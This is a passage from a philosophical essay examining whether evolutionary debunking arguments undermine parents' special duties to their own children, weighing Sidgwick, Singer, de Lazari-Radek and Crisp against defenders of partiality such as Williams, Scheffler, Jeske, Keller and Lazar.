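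Neither universal benevolence nor egoism, the two principles in conflict here, includes the claim that the payer's child comes first. Universal benevolence favours the stranger, and egoism implies that a parent who felt no affection for the child should keep the money. Sidgwick did not include parents' special duties among his self-evident principles and examined them separately.

### The orphan on the island

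Sidgwick accepted that parents have these duties in society as it is, because society divides the work of raising children among the adults. But he thought children might turn out healthier and wiser under other arrangements, such as large tax-funded institutions run by physicians and philosophers. To consider the duty apart from any such arrangement, he imagined that he and his family were castaways on a desert island, where they found an abandoned orphan. He asked whether he would be less bound to feed the orphan than his own children, and concluded that a greater duty to one's own children is "certainly not self-evident" when another child's happiness depends on one just as much. The treatment case meets that condition, since neither patient can find the money elsewhere.

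One reply is that parents owe their children more because they brought them into the world. Sidgwick thought this reasoning led to absurd results. A child who would otherwise not have existed could demand only a life slightly better than not existing. The parents could take away any happiness beyond that, or even painlessly end the child's life, as long as it had been worth living so far. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the duty arises because existence is a gift. It is less effective against a parent who says, "I caused this child to need care, so I should provide it," because a person who causes a need usually has more responsibility than others for meeting it.

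Sidgwick saw no need for an evolutionary argument as well. Nobody had shown that the causes of his own axioms tended to make them false, and he thought it superfluous to discredit everyday maxims by their origins when reflection had already shown that they were not self-evident. But other people reflect on the same question and reach the opposite conclusion. Roger Crisp (2025), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, calls Sidgwick's claim about children "somewhat remarkable" and strongly suspects that the vast majority of rational people would reject it. Crisp shares much of Sidgwick's method, so he is not objecting to the whole approach. If careful people have conflicting convictions, they need some other way to decide which to trust, and Singer looked for one in biology.

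### Singer and Greene on evolved intuitions

The biologist E. O. Wilson suggested in 1975 that the time might have come to hand ethics from philosophers to scientists. In *The Expanding Circle*, Singer (1981) rejected this proposal but agreed that biology could help explain where ethics came from. He traced ethics to the altruism of social animals, such as dolphins that hold a wounded companion at the surface for hours so that it can breathe. The title refers to the historian W. E. H. Lecky's description of how benevolence spreads from the family to a class, a nation, all humanity and finally animals. Singer thought that reasoning drives much of this expansion, and compared it to an escalator that can carry people further than they meant to go. Once people have to justify their conduct to others in their group, they find it hard to explain why outsiders' interests should count for less.

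In *Ethics and Intuitions*, Singer (2005) argued that if common moral intuitions are "the biological residue of our evolutionary history", it isn't clear why they should have any authority over what we do. One of Singer's examples comes from David Hume, who observed that a man's natural love is strongest for his children and weakens through nephews and cousins to strangers. Hume added that people's sense of duty follows "the common and natural course of our passions". Kin selection explains why the passions have this order. It also helps explain Hume's observation that people have no natural love of mankind as such. Natural selection between species is too slow and rare to favour concern for someone merely because they are human.

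Singer explains friendship in a similar way. A monkey that picks parasites off every other monkey helps many that never return the favour, so selection favours monkeys that distinguish between those who reciprocate and those who cheat. In humans, the same pressure could have produced loyalty to friends and a feeling of obligation towards them.

One objection to the sibling studies is that they measured generosity, not beliefs about obligation. Hume's remark that our sense of duty follows our affections suggests an answer. If he is right, a bias in affection will also bias beliefs about duty. Hume was a very good observer of human nature, but researchers would still have to test his claim.

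Singer also uses a study by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and colleagues, who told people about a brother and sister, Julie and Mark, who have sex once on holiday. They use two forms of contraception, tell nobody and feel closer afterwards. Most people immediately say this was wrong, then mention dangers that the story rules out. Many keep their verdict even after they run out of reasons. Singer infers that people often use reasoning to defend a judgment they have already made.

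A debunker would expect parents to do the same when they explain why their child should come first. But parents are unlikely to run out of reasons as quickly. They can say that the child trusts them, that they know what the child needs, or that they are responsible for the child's existence. To show that these are rationalisations, researchers would have to vary the reasons and see whether the judgment changed.

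Most people would divert a runaway trolley so that it killed one person instead of five, but would not push a man off a footbridge to stop it, although the numbers are the same. The psychologist Joshua Greene and colleagues used brain scans to study this difference and connected the reluctance to push with emotion. Singer (2007), in *Should We Trust Our Moral Intuitions*, argued that it makes no ethical difference whether a way of harming people is ancient or new. On this view, killing people with bombs is no better than clubbing them to death. A critic of partiality can likewise argue that ancestors who put their own children first left more descendants, but that this has no bearing on which patient the payer should help.

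In *Moral Tribes* (2013), Greene focuses on conflicts between groups. He compares the moral mind to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. The automatic settings are emotions such as loyalty, guilt and anger at cheats, which evolved because they helped otherwise selfish people cooperate within a group. They are good at settling conflicts between "me" and "us", but they often make conflicts between "us" and "them" worse, because each side is equally sure it is right. Greene recommends the manual mode for these conflicts, which is slow, deliberate reasoning guided by a utilitarian standard that gives equal weight to everyone's happiness.

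Greene's criticism of intuition is more limited than Singer's. He thinks the automatic settings work well for everyday life among people who know one another, so someone could accept his argument and still trust the feeling that they should help a friend who helped them last week. They would have more reason to distrust the feeling that their own country deserves the first shipment of a scarce vaccine.

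### Three conditions for trusting an intuition

De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012) give the most systematic version of the argument in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*. Replying to Sharon Street's evolutionary challenge to objective moral truth, they argue that evolution can resolve Sidgwick's dualism in favour of impartiality. Darwin had already suggested that if humans had evolved to live like bees, mothers would think it their duty to kill their fertile daughters. Sidgwick answered that this might cast doubt on everyday moral rules but did not affect the abstract principle of benevolence. De Lazari-Radek and Singer set out to show why benevolence would be an exception.

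They begin with a test for intuitions. Schultz, in *The Point of View of the Universe*, a review of the book of that name that de Lazari-Radek and Singer published in 2014, quotes the three conditions that an intuition must meet to have the highest possible reliability:

1. Careful reflection leads to a conviction that it is self-evident.
2. Other careful thinkers independently agree.
3. No plausible explanation presents it as the outcome of a psychological process that doesn't track the truth.

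Sidgwick had similar versions of the first two conditions, but the third is new. It is easier to show that a belief fails the third condition than to establish the causal premise of Kahane's general debunking argument, because a plausible off-track explanation is enough to count against the belief. Failing the condition is correspondingly less damaging, since an intuition that fails it may still be true, though its reliability is in some doubt.

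De Lazari-Radek and Singer then argue that partial beliefs fail the third condition. *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism* (Singer and de Lazari-Radek 2016), a later reply to critics, lists the people evolution would lead us to care about: ourselves, our relatives, those we can cooperate with for mutual benefit, and members of small face-to-face groups, typically of no more than 200. We would therefore tend to believe that these people's interests should come first whether or not this was true.

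Universal benevolence has no such explanation, according to de Lazari-Radek and Singer, because making sacrifices to help strangers normally reduces one's reproductive success. They explain why people believe in it by arguing that reason evolved as a package. The ability to reason helped our ancestors solve practical problems, but it also enables people to do advanced mathematics and physics, which had no survival value. They suggest that it also enables people to grasp moral truths, and that evolution could not have removed this ability without removing others that were extremely useful. They cite thinkers in the Jewish, Christian, Confucian, Buddhist and Hindu traditions as evidence of independent agreement. They conclude that universal benevolence meets all three conditions and that egoism does not, so people have most reason to do what is best for everyone.

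De Lazari-Radek and Singer admit that it is uncertain whether reason comes as a package. Evolution tends to proceed piecemeal, and mathematical and deductive reasoning use different parts of the brain, so moral reasoning might be separate too. They say that their argument would be undermined if further research showed that there was no package. Hauskeller (2015), in *Lazari-Radek and Singer on the Objectivity of Ethics*, objects that even if reason is a package, this explains only how people *could* have acquired an ability to grasp moral truths and doesn't show that they did. Crisp doubts that the traditions agree, because most of them base beneficence on roles and reciprocity, which are far from an impersonal utilitarian principle. Kahane argues that if the evolutionary argument works against partiality, it also undermines the conviction that suffering is bad.

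These criticisms mostly concern the case for benevolence. The case against partial intuitions could succeed even if that case failed, but people would then have reason to doubt both sides of Sidgwick's conflict, which would remain unresolved.

### Two replies about partial beliefs

Crisp questions the third condition with an example from arithmetic. Evolution can presumably explain why people are able to add, but this doesn't make anyone doubt that 7 + 5 = 12. Singer and de Lazari-Radek answer that the cases differ because ancestors with false mathematical beliefs, such as that two lions plus two lions makes three, would have been less likely to survive. Moral beliefs could be useful without being true, so their usefulness is not evidence that they are true.

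Brad Hooker, the rule consequentialist, looks for a common-sense belief about relatives that evolution can't explain. He suggests that we should give a large benefit to an old, infertile relative rather than a small benefit to a young, fertile one, whereas a disposition to spread our genes would favour the younger relative. Singer and de Lazari-Radek agree, but point out that universal benevolence also favours the larger benefit, so the example supports their view. To defend partiality, Hooker would need to add a stranger who could gain even more than the old relative, and argue that the relative should still come first.

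They also have an explanation for that belief. Children learn morality from their parents and other elders, most of whom are parents themselves, so the lessons may well favour the teachers' interests. This explanation doesn't depend on genes, so it is useful against critics who think culture influences moral beliefs more than natural selection does. It fits children's duties to elderly parents especially well, but it is less obvious why parents would teach a morality that requires them to make large sacrifices for their children.

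Singer and de Lazari-Radek describe their argument for benevolence and against egoism as "persuasive but not decisive". In the 2012 article, as Crisp quotes it, they allow that people may have a greater obligation to their own children than to strangers, but they require a justification that does not simply infer the truth of this obligation from the strength of people's feelings about it. An argument that children do best when their own parents look after them could meet this requirement. Crisp finds the requirement very plausible but thinks that it applies equally to universal benevolence, and that kin altruism can also claim to be self-evident.

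### Why self-interest is a different target

De Lazari-Radek and Singer aim their argument mainly at egoism, because that was the rival that worried Sidgwick. But evolution explains favouritism towards relatives better than it explains egoism. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane, asked whether he would die for his brother, is supposed to have said no, but that he would die for two brothers or eight cousins. Singer and de Lazari-Radek point out that these numbers are slightly too low. Two brothers carry, on average, only as many of his genes as he does, so his genes would not gain unless he saved three brothers or nine cousins. Egoism would never require him to die for relatives he didn't care about.

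Crisp therefore argues that egoism and universal benevolence both extend what evolution produces, egoism towards partiality and benevolence towards impartiality. Singer and de Lazari-Radek concede that egoism is not the principle evolution would select for, but they still think it is easier to debunk than benevolence, because looking after oneself usually helps one's genes and sacrificing oneself for strangers usually doesn't. If they are right, the belief that one should put one's children first is even easier to debunk than egoism, since it is closer to what natural selection favours.

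The two beliefs also need different defences. *Bound to Aim at Good Generally* (Paytas 2015) defends the view that equal goods deserve equal concern whoever enjoys them, and considers several ways to resist it. An egoist can insist that each person has reason to pursue only what is good relative to them. Someone who wants to favour loved ones can instead claim that partiality within loving relationships is itself part of what makes the world good, and refuting the egoist's claim would not refute this one.

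The philosopher Derek Parfit imagines a shipwreck in which you can save either your own life or the life of a stranger who would live somewhat longer. He thinks you have sufficient reason to save yourself, because the outcome would be only slightly worse and you have so much to lose. Singer and de Lazari-Radek reply that the stranger has even more to lose, so your reason looks stronger only from your own standpoint.

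Suppose your child is in the water instead of you. Many people would admire someone who gave up their own life for the stranger but would be horrified by a parent who gave up their child's. A person can waive their own interests, but a child may have a claim that the parent has no right to waive. Debunking egoism would remove at most a *permission* to favour oneself, but most people believe parents have a *duty* to favour their children.

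### Crisp on wasting value

Crisp's position has changed. In a 2006 book he defended something like Sidgwick's dualism, but in 2018 he gave a lecture called "Against Partiality". The University of Leeds' *Philosophy Seminar* (2018) announced a separate talk in which he would criticise Parfit's arguments for giving priority to those we love, partly using Parfit's own theory of personal identity.

Crisp (2025) begins with the modest principle that if two acts are otherwise alike, the fact that one produces more happiness is a reason to choose it. Rights, desert or ties to relatives and friends might outweigh that reason. To answer the objection that maximising happiness can lead to injustice, Crisp imagines two acts that involve exactly the same injustice, one of which produces more happiness. He thinks no reasonable person could deny that the extra happiness counts in favour of that act. He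 then imagines two outcomes that differ only in whether he or another innocent person does better. Here he is more inclined to suspect that evolution explains his preference for himself.

The first judgment depends on value and the second on identity, which Crisp considers a less secure basis. He imagines visiting two planets. The inhabitants of one are willing to sacrifice value for no reason. Those of the other are completely unselfish and give up their own good for others without caring whose good it is. Crisp finds it easier to doubt the rationality of the first group.

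Crisp adds that egoism depends on ordinary ideas about what a person is. Parfit thought that a person's continued existence consists only in connections between experiences, and wrote that after accepting this he felt less separate from other people. Crisp points out that an egoist could agree with Parfit and aim to make one connected series of experiences as good as possible. But Crisp has become more sympathetic to a Buddhist view that there is no lasting self. If that view is right, there could still be more or less well-being, but it would be hard to say whose good an egoist should pursue.

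This argument works better against self-interest than against parental favouritism. A payer who chooses their child gives up some value, but believes that the relationship is a reason to do so. Under Crisp's modest principle, the stranger's greater benefit matters, but other reasons can outweigh it. His unselfish aliens give up only their *own* good. If they also let their children go without treatment whenever a stranger would gain slightly more, many visitors would admire them less. The Buddhist view might threaten parental duties too, since without lasting selves there are no lasting parents or children, but few people would accept such a large claim about persons to settle how to spend some money. Crisp himself thinks philosophers should suspend judgment when equally capable colleagues disagree with them.

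### The four patients

The argument is simplest when the first patient is the payer's own child. Kin selection offers a plausible off-track explanation of the conviction that the child should come first, so the conviction fails the third condition. Debunking it doesn't by itself favour the stranger, but Crisp's modest principle, which a defender of partiality can also accept, gives the payer some reason to choose the patient who would benefit more. If the payer's only reason for choosing the child was a strong conviction, they have no reliable reason to weigh against this one. A payer who has a separate argument for parental duties can still choose the child.

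Kin selection doesn't explain a preference for a compatriot the payer has never met, and a nation is far larger than the groups of 200 that Singer and de Lazari-Radek have in mind. Greene's theory is more useful, because emotions that evolved to support cooperation in small groups can apparently extend to much larger ones, just as the schoolboys in Bristol began to favour others who supposedly liked the same painter. National schooling and politics probably explain much of the remaining preference. The third condition requires only a plausible explanation, so the debunker can combine these causes without knowing exactly how much each contributes.

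A preference for fellow believers probably owes more to teaching. A debunker might say that religions encourage loyalty among their members because loyal congregations last longer, whether or not believers owe one another more. But de Lazari-Radek and Singer also treat agreement between religious traditions as support for universal benevolence, so they need to explain why religious teaching is good evidence for concern for everyone but poor evidence for special concern for fellow believers. They could answer that a religion benefits more directly from its members' loyalty to one another than from their generosity to outsiders.

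The debunkers' most uncomfortable example is racial partiality. Schultz notes that Sidgwick himself suggested that people should show more kindness to members of their own race than to "black or yellow men", which de Lazari-Radek and Singer acknowledge as one of his failures. The experiments with basketball shirts suggest that people notice race partly because it predicts alliances in their society, which has nothing to do with what they owe anyone. Most people now reject the intuition that they should favour their own race, though it seemed natural to many Victorians. A defender of parental duties can't distinguish parental from racial partiality just by saying that parents feel strongly about their children, because a committed racist may feel just as strongly about race.

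## The case that relationships themselves ground duties

Singer and de Lazari-Radek ask for a defence of parental duties that doesn't rest on the strength of parents' feelings. Shelly Kagan (1982) made much the same demand for moral principles in general in *Does Consequentialism Demand Too Much?* He argued that an intuition in favour of a principle hardly justifies it, and that philosophers who want to get beyond "mere intuition mongering" must look for deeper foundations.

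Philosophers who treat some partiality as basic trace it to three different sources. The projects view starts from the commitments that shape a person's life, the relationships view from the relationship itself, and the individuals view from the value of the person one loves. None of these views derives the payer's reason to help the child from an impartial rule. A debunker will ask whether any part of these defences would remain without appeal to the conviction that the child comes first.

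### One thought too many

Much of this debate goes back to an example by the philosopher Bernard Williams. A man on a pier sees two people drowning, his wife and a stranger, and can save only one. Williams thinks he should simply save his wife. If he also needs to reflect that morality permits husbands to do this, he has had "one thought too many". Um's *Solving the Puzzle of Partiality* pairs this example with one by Michael Stocker, in which a friend visits you in hospital. You would be glad to hear that she came because you are her friend, and less glad to hear that she came out of duty or because visits promote general happiness.

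Impartial theorists often reply that their theories explain what makes an act right, not what people should think about when they act. Brogaard (2023), in *Moral Partiality and Duties of Love*, considers a Kantian version of this reply. Kant required people to act only on principles that would be valid for anyone in a similar situation. A Kantian can treat this test as a way to find out what our general duties are, which need not be applied while someone is drowning. Brogaard finds the reply promising but incomplete. In her version of the drowning-wife case, the husband applies the test, finds that he may save his wife, and saves her. She is unhappy when he explains this, because he treated saving her as something he was permitted to do, while she believes he owed it to her.

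A debunker can agree with Williams about the husband on the pier. The payer in the treatment case has time to think, and asking where a conviction comes from is not cold when nobody is drowning. Our dislike of the calculating husband may also have an evolutionary explanation, since anyone would want an ally who helps without first checking whether he has to. Williams's example is much better evidence of what love is like than of what people owe to those they love.

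### Ground projects

Williams also had a deeper argument, about what gives people reasons to act. He used the term "ground projects" for commitments that are fundamental to a person's identity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that someone who gives up these projects, even because morality requires it, will have no reason left to be moral or to go on living. A completely impartial morality would therefore risk destroying the motives it relies on. For many parents, bringing up a child is such a project, and they would have to abandon it if they treated the child as one patient among many.

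This explains why the payer has a reason that a bystander lacks. The child is worth no more than the stranger, but the payer has built a life around the child. Sarah Stroud also bases partiality on the value of projects and commitments. Her 2010 essay "Permissible Partiality, Projects, and Plural Agency" connects this basis to acting together. If two spouses run a household or raise a family together, each pursues a project of their own by looking after the other.

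However, people can normally drop their projects. Keller (2013) argues in *Partiality* that investing in a project, however heavily, cannot morally bind someone to it. A novelist who abandons a half-finished book may disappoint herself, but a father who loses interest in his young son still has to feed him. Scheffler (2004) identifies an asymmetry of this kind in *Projects, Relationships, and Reasons*. As Betzler (2025) explains Scheffler's position in *Accounting for the Normative Force of Project-Dependent Reasons*, ignoring the reasons that come from a friendship wrongs the friend, while ignoring the reasons that come from a project wrongs nobody.

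Betzler thinks that people can still be open to criticism for dropping a project. Her example is Anna, who has campaigned for years to save the rainforest. Others could reasonably criticise Anna if she claimed to value the cause but simply moved on to another. But Betzler accepts that this fault is not a moral one, and the child's claim on the payer needs a stronger basis. If the payer had only neglected part of their own life, the child would have no complaint.

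Critics also find the projects view self-centred. Parents who pay for treatment are usually thinking about their child, not about what gives their own lives meaning. A defender can answer that the project justifies the payment and love for the child motivates it. Williams cannot easily give this answer, because he criticised impartial theories for giving the husband the wrong thought, and impartial theorists can separate justification from motive in the same way.

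The projects view does have a good answer to the debunker. Natural selection may well explain why so many people build their lives around their children, but learning where a commitment came from doesn't show that it is false, because a commitment is not a belief. Williams's argument would also protect Anna's campaign or a painter's career, and kin selection favours neither. The projects view therefore gives the payer some support without assuming that parents owe their children more than they owe strangers.

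The support has limits. It amounts only to a permission, whereas most parents believe they have a duty. The permission seems to cover any deep enough commitment, including a racist's devotion to his race. It also depends on the assumption that people may put their own lives ahead of others' greater needs, which is close to the egoism that Singer and de Lazari-Radek set out to debunk.

### Valuing a relationship for its own sake

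The philosopher G. E. Moore counted personal relationships among the greatest goods, but held that, like other goods, they are only something to promote, so that there is as much of them as possible. In *Value and Friendship* (2014), Thomas Hurka contrasts this with T. M. Scanlon's view. Scanlon agrees that people who value friendship have reasons to keep their friends and make new ones, and perhaps to encourage friendship among others. But he thinks they will see themselves as having reasons, above all, to be good friends to the friends they have.

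Samuel Scheffler uses a similar idea to argue that relationships give people reasons to favour one another. His argument has roughly this form:

1. To value a relationship for its own sake is, in part, to be disposed to treat the other person's needs, interests and desires as reasons for action that one would not have without the relationship.
2. People value some of their relationships in this way, and are right to do so.
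3. So people are right to see those relationships as giving them reasons to favour one another.

The first premise is plausible. Suppose a woman says she values her friendship with a colleague for its own sake. The colleague falls ill, and she sees no more reason to visit him than to visit any other patient. Most people would conclude that she doesn't value the friendship, or values it only because it is useful to her. Betzler describes Scheffler as holding that valuing something also involves believing that it is valuable and being emotionally vulnerable to what happens to it.

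The second premise needs more support, because people can value things that don't deserve it. Niko Kolodny argues that personal relationships ground special obligations because they have "final value", meaning they are worth valuing as ends and not just for what they lead to. He also proposes a test for which relationships count.

Um finds it absurd that the relationship between a parent and a child would be valuable regardless of whether it made them happier. His own theory suggests how to soften this objection. A boy named Jayden gets a toy gorilla for Christmas from his father, who thought hard about what he would like and worked to afford it. Alice wants a toy gorilla just as much and gets an identical one from an anonymous benefactor. Only Jayden's toy expresses love. Um says that the relationship makes the gift special, but he places the intrinsic value in what the two people do together,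 which forms part of a good life for both. He adds that people who love each other want each other to enjoy helping, so a wife would be disappointed to discover that making her happy did nothing for her husband.

Kolodny's defenders could accept most of this, since Jayden and his father can exchange gifts in this way only because of their relationship. But the stranger in the treatment case may also have a father who buys him presents. If loving activities are what matter, the payer still needs a reason to protect their own family's first.

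Keller's main complaint about the relationships view is that people want their friends to be moved by the thought of them, not by the thought of the friendship. The distinction between motive and justification helps answer this complaint too. In his review of a book by Diane Jeske for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Keller himself raises the possibility that people's reasons for acting well in a relationship refer to objective values even if their motives do not.

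Scheffler's argument makes the debunker's conclusion harder to live with. A parent who accepted that conclusion could not give up only a belief about duty and go on valuing the relationship with the child in the same way. But this difficulty does not show that the conclusion is false. Kin selection would be expected to produce the disposition described in the first premise, so a debunker can accept that premise and deny that people are *right* to value their relationships in this way. A man who values membership of his race for its own sake will also see it as a source of reasons. Kolodny's claim about final value has to distinguish family relationships from this case, and if the evidence for the claim is that family relationships seem valuable to the people in them, the debunker will ask why they seem valuable.

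Brogaard tries to isolate the effect of a relationship by keeping everything else the same. Xander has two identical cars and has promised to lend one to his wife, Cordelia, and the other to his building contractor. Both have essential meetings the next day, some 50 miles away in opposite directions. Then somebody steals one of the cars. Brogaard thinks Xander can excuse himself to the contractor by pointing out that he also promised Cordelia a car, but cannot excuse himself to Cordelia by pointing to his promise to the contractor. Because the two promises are otherwise alike, she concludes that the marriage makes the difference.

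If other people share this judgment, the example shows that they treat the tie as important in its own right. A debunker already accepts that they do, and asks whether they are right to. Brogaard also discusses the film *Death in Brunswick*, in which Carl accidentally stabs a man and begs his best friend, Dave, not to call the police. Dave hides the body in somebody else's coffin and lies to the dead man's wife and son. Brogaard says Dave has not failed as a friend, whatever else he has done. Perhaps he hasn't, but anyone who distrusts coalitional psychology would expect people to feel that loyalty matters even in this case.

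### Jeske's fundamental reasons

In *Friendship and the Grounds of Reasons*, Jeske (2008) argues that reasons to care for one's intimates need no further ground. A person's reason to eat a sandwich depends on wanting one, whereas the reason not to cause suffering applies to everybody, whatever they want. A reason to look after a friend applies only to that person's friends, but it doesn't disappear when they stop feeling like it. Jeske concludes that it can't be reduced to desires or to impartial values, and that people know about it directly, by intuition. She adds that such reasons seem puzzling only because philosophers insist on dividing reasons into moral and non-moral ones and expect all the moral ones to be alike.

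These reasons don't justify everything that people do for those close to them. In *The scope and limits of partiality*, Jeske (2024) argues that people also have fundamental reasons to care for anyone in need, whether an intimate or a stranger. So the payer in the treatment case has a fundamental reason to help the child and another to help the stranger, and the parental tie alone doesn't determine whom the payer should help.

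In his review, Keller objects that Jeske never explains how intuition could give people access to moral facts that exist independently of their minds. He also finds it odd that reasons of intimacy should be either present or absent, and asks whether one has them towards a hairdresser or after a first date. His sharpest criticism is that Jeske relies on common sense selectively. She uses it to show that friends have special reasons to help one another, but rejects the equally common view that siblings have fundamental obligations to each other, because she believes that such reasons arise only in relationships people enter voluntarily. Keller asks why we should trust common sense about friends if it is wrong about siblings.

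Jeske can fairly reply that every moral theory has to start with some claim it doesn't argue for, and that Sidgwick also claimed to know his principle of benevolence by reflection alone. But this gives her no support independent of the intuition. In her comparison with sandwiches and suffering, she assumes that there are reasons to favour friends and then works out what kind of reasons they must be.

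Her restriction to voluntary relationships still leaves her view open to debunking. She gives up fundamental duties to siblings, the relatives in the studies of kin detection, but keeps the duties of people who chose to become parents, which are an even easier target for the debunker. She also keeps friendship, which Singer explains by the advantages of returning favours.

### The loved person's own value

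Keller thinks that what matters is the other person, rather than one's own life or the relationship. In his example, you stand on the lower level of a pier with a life preserver, and a companion on the upper level can see who is in the water. The companion tells you, in turn, that you have a good reason to throw the preserver, that someone is drowning, that it is someone you care about, that it is a good friend, and finally that it is Donald. Keller thinks that your motive is complete only when you hear Donald's name. Learning that Donald is inhaling the water through his nose rather than his mouth would add nothing. Keller concludes that your reason is about Donald himself.

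But the stranger's life is worth as much as Donald's. To explain why you have a special reason to save Donald, Keller borrows a distinction from the philosopher Jonathan Dancy. A *favourer* is a fact that counts in favour of an act. An *enabler* is a fact that allows another fact to count in favour of an act but doesn't do so itself. If you promised someone a lift to the airport, the promise is a favourer, and the fact that nobody forced you to make it is an enabler. In the treatment case, the favourer is that the treatment would be good for this child. The enabler is that the payer is the child's parent, which explains why the payer has a special reason and a bystander doesn't.

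Um makes two objections. First, only one person is drowning in Keller's example, so it shows what completes a motive to save Donald, but not what completes a motive to save him *instead of* someone else. Second, when people have to explain a preference, they mention the relationship. If someone asks why you repaired a friend's car, you could say that it was good for her. If they then ask why you didn't repair a stranger's car, you will have to say that she is your friend, which sounds like a reason rather than a background condition.

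Keller could answer that such questions often reveal enablers. If you keep one promise and break another, you might explain that you made the second under threat. That explains why you treated the two promises differently, but your reason for keeping the first was still that you had made it, not that nobody had threatened you.

A passer-by who has never met Donald also has a good reason to save him, which remains awkward for the view that friendship enables the reason. Lord (2016), in *Justifying Partiality*, draws on *modifiers*, which make an existing reason weigh more or less. Suppose that everyone has a reason of weight 10 to help the child recover and a reason of weight 12 to give the stranger a somewhat greater benefit. If being the child's parent multiplies the first weight by 1.5, the parent's reason to help the child weighs 15, and the child should get the money.

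In this invented example, a debunker can accept the 10 and the 12, since both depend on how much good the treatment would do. The individuals view therefore provides a reason to help the child that has nothing to do with evolved favouritism. But the *preference* for the child depends entirely on the 1.5, which the debunker would challenge. An impartial person would say that the correct figure is 1. Keller's pier and Um's car show how people think about their friends, but the only reason they give to believe that the figure is above 1 is that it seems to be. Calling the relationship an enabler or a modifier doesn't supply another reason.

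### Duties that nobody agreed to

Some opponents of associative duties argue that such duties would be unfair, either to the people who have them or to everyone else. These objections don't depend on where people's convictions about the duties come from. Scheffler (1994) sets out both in *Families, Nations, and Strangers*. He neither defends nor rejects associative duties there, but aims to explain why the duties trouble even people who believe in them.

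The *voluntarist objection* is made on behalf of the people who have the duties. Voluntarists hold that people can acquire special responsibilities only by doing something to take them on, such as accepting them, joining the group or willingly taking the benefits of membership. People choose their clubs and usually their spouses, but not their parents or siblings, and most don't choose their country.

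Lange describes three replies for those who still think grown children owe their parents something. They can argue that the duty is contractual, that it resembles a contractual duty in the relevant respect, or that some duties don't need consent. Scheffler doubts that a contract could explain the full range of associative duties, because people recognise them towards relatives, teammates, comrades and compatriots they have never met. A contract also gives the wrong explanation in some of the clearest cases, since few people think parents have special duties to their children only if they have committed to putting them first.

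Voluntarists therefore have to reject many duties that most people accept, and Jeske is willing to do this. According to Keller, one of her arguments is that many rival views would allow wrongdoing to impose special obligations on its victims. Someone forced into a relationship might then have special obligations to the people who forced them into it.

The third reply seems the strongest, because people also have general duties they never agreed to, such as the duty to warn a neighbour whose drink is poisoned. A voluntarist can answer that this duty rarely demands much, whereas a duty to an ailing parent can take over someone's life. That is a good reason to limit how demanding unchosen duties can be, but not to deny that they exist. The voluntarist objection also matters less for the payer than it would for the payer's brother or grown-up daughter, since most parents did something to become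 parents.

### The In Group

Scheffler's *distributive objection* is that special duties are unfair to outsiders. Suppose A, B and C have no ties and owe one another the same. A and B then join a club, which Scheffler calls the In Group, and acquire duties to put each other first. C now has a weaker claim on A and B than they have on each other, but C has no associates and still owes them as much as before. In addition to the rewards of membership, A and B each get priority when either needs the other's help.

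The unfairness increases if A and B are rich. C gains little by forming a group with other poor people, because the rich will put one another first and leave the poor to help each other. Many people find this troubling when the groups are nations, and Scheffler sees no obvious reason for them to be less troubled when the groups are families.

One reply is that rewarding relationships are among the greatest goods in life and require people to commit to putting each other first, so morality must allow such commitments. Scheffler points out that C also has interests, which may be more urgent. The reply also explains only why A *may* favour B, not why A must. People often have a legitimate interest in doing something that doesn't benefit others, but this doesn't normally make it wrong for them to benefit others instead.

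Lange mentions another reply, that A and B come to owe each other more without owing C any less. This works well if A can meet both duties. But in the treatment case the money will pay for only one patient, and the extra duty to the child means the stranger goes without.

A defender can also accept that the objection limits special duties. *Cosmopolitan Egalitarianism*, a reply to Scheffler, calls his position a "moderate cosmopolitanism", which recognises special responsibilities that don't derive from anything else but requires people to balance them against equality. Jeske's reasons to help anyone in need would have a similar effect. On such a view, the payer might be right to choose the child if the stranger's need is only somewhat greater, but wrong if it is much greater.

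The distributive objection strengthens the debunker's case because it gives the payer a reason to choose the stranger, which debunking alone does not. The objection is that the stranger is made worse off by a relationship from which they get nothing.

### Lazar on betrayal

Seth Lazar, in *The Justification of Associative Duties*, argues that philosophers have mostly defended these duties in the wrong way. The usual defence says that close relationships make people's lives go much better, that people can't have them without recognising duties to one another, and that they should therefore recognise those duties. Lazar thinks this defence can't account for the duties people really have, although it looks like a promising answer to a debunker, who also cares about well-being.

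Lazar's first example is a father whose infant son is trapped in a house as a bushfire closes in. Lazar thinks the father may have a duty to take a risk that he would not have to take for a stranger's child. If that duty rests on what the relationship adds to the father's own life, it is hard to see why he should risk his whole life to protect that benefit. Basing the duty on the total benefit to everyone in the relationship doesn't solve the problem, because a tie between millions of citizens might produce more total benefit than a family does. People would then have stronger duties to their fellow citizens than to their children.

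An adult son may also reject his father and refuse any benefit from him. On the usual defence, the father's duties would then lapse, but Lazar thinks a son can't cancel his father's duties in this way. Loyalty can even require someone to endanger a relationship. Suppose your best friend adores her father, and his crimes are putting her life at risk. You may owe it to her to tell the police, although she might never forgive you. A duty that exists to keep the friendship going could not require this.

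Lazar argues instead that duties are appropriate responses to the value of a relationship. People can respond to something's value by promoting it, but also by protecting, respecting or honouring it. Someone who destroys a holy object removes it from the world and also desecrates it. Someone who abandons a friend in trouble likewise harms her and also betrays her. Only a friend can commit that betrayal, which explains why the duty belongs to the friend and not to a bystander. Lazar calls the relationship a "moral amplifier" because it strengthens the duties one already has to anybody. This resembles multiplying a reason by 1.5, but Lazar also explains what the extra weight consists of.

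This account suggests an answer to the voluntarist. Lazar stresses that people can't choose whether to perform their duties. That isn't enough by itself, because a promise also binds people who have changed their minds, and they chose to make it. The better answer is that things can deserve respect whether or not we chose to encounter them. If a relationship has that sort of value, a person born into it may owe something to the others in it. A voluntarist will still ask why the relationship's value should bind someone who never wanted it.

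Lazar offers less to outsiders. He holds that a duty keeps its force even when a stronger one overrides it, so the payer who chooses the child is still answerable to the stranger. This recognises the stranger's claim but leaves the stranger untreated.

Lazar's answer to the debunker is also weaker than the defence he rejects. He introduces the theory of appropriate responses without defending it, and says that giving a plausible account of associative duties would be part of its justification. The convictions about the burning house and the rejected father therefore support the theory, so Lazar can't then use the theory to defend them. His method is reasonable for someone who already trusts those convictions, but a debunker doesn't. Kin selection would favour few, if any, convictions more directly than the belief that a father must run into a fire for his own son.

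The intuition about the friend with the criminal father is harder to debunk, because evolved loyalty would presumably lead you to keep your ally and say nothing. But anyone who cared about the friend's safety would have a reason to call the police, whether or not they knew her. The example therefore does little to show that friendship adds a duty of its own.

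## The case that impartial morality permits favouritism

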